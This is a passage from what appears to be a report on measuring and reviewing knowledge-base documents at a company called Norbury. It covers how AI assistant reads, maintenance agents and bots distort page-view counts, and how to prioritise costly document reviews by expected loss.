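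Other products also separate the sources of use. Guru's *Individual Card Usage Analytics* breaks down each card's use by where it happened, including use by other software through the API. Guru's *Adoption Analytics Dashboard* puts AI tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol in an "other" category with automation software. Zendesk has a separate dashboard for AI-generated answers. Salesforce's *Knowledge Article View Stat Resource* documents a command that raises an article's view count by one, so a developer who connects an assistant can decide whether the assistant's use of an article counts as a view.

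If AI reads don't count, useful documents can look abandoned. But counting every read can distort the usage signal. If each of Norbury's 800 employees asked an assistant one question a day and it read ten pages for each answer, it would add 8,000 views a day, while human visits from search might add 800. Most of the signal would then reflect which pages the assistant's retriever ranks highly, and feeding those counts back into the ranker would strengthen the popularity loop.

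Maintenance software can distort the counts even more. A curation agent that opened every page once a month would keep any page from reaching a 180-day inactivity window. It could also raise the share of pages viewed to 100% without helping anyone. Outside bots can also distort the counts. In *Has anyone else experienced a huge spike in page views*, Hill (2024) reported more than 8,000 views of a Confluence site in one day, up from the usual 200 to 500. Another user suspected that bots collecting text for AI training were responsible.

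Norbury should record human visits, citations in AI answers and maintenance reads separately. Citations are the most useful AI figure, if Norbury counts each document at most once per question, because they show that a document contributed to an answer somebody wanted. But the restore runbook will get few citations until the database fails, so a low citation count can't justify removing it either.

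Ordinary view counts can also be wrong. Atlassian's *Exported space analytics data shows "Last Viewed = 0"* describes an unresolved bug in which exported data shows no views for pages that people have recently opened. It seems to affect "brief" visits, which Confluence defines as under 20 seconds. An engineer who opens a runbook to copy one command could make such a visit.

### Clutter, review costs and uncertain losses

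Using the highest band for removal will protect some useless pages. Suppose Norbury protects 3,000 documents and half of them don't deserve it. The undeserving half would add about 22 pages to a search with 600 matches, and most of those pages would get no boost, so the harm to everyday searches should be small. An outdated page that contradicts a current one is a more serious problem, but a critical label doesn't protect a page that has a verified replacement. Limiting the number of top labels would reduce the remaining clutter.

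Reviews could become expensive. If 50 runbooks needed a £2,000 test every three months, Norbury would spend £400,000 a year. When the budget is smaller than that, it should start where a pound of checking addresses the largest expected loss:

priority = chance that the document is wrong × r × W / K

The restore runbook, last checked three years ago, has a priority of about 67, and the breach procedure, last checked two years ago, has a priority of about 11. A page that could cost at most £50 a year isn't worth a £300 check even if it is certainly wrong. Most of Norbury's 40,000 documents would be like this, so they would never need a scheduled review.

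The estimated losses may also look more certain than they are, but Norbury can test them by adding them up. If all 2,000 high-band documents were worth as much as the restore runbook, they would save £120 million a year, which is implausible for a haulage company with 800 employees. Either most of those documents must be worth far less, or their owners have counted the same outage many times.

Decisions about removal are less sensitive to such errors because they depend only on broad bands. If Norbury's estimates of the loss per occasion were all ten times too high, the correct figure would be £2,500 rather than £25,000 for the breach procedure, and £1,200 rather than £12,000 for the design record. Both documents and the runbook would stay in the same band, so Norbury would still keep all three.
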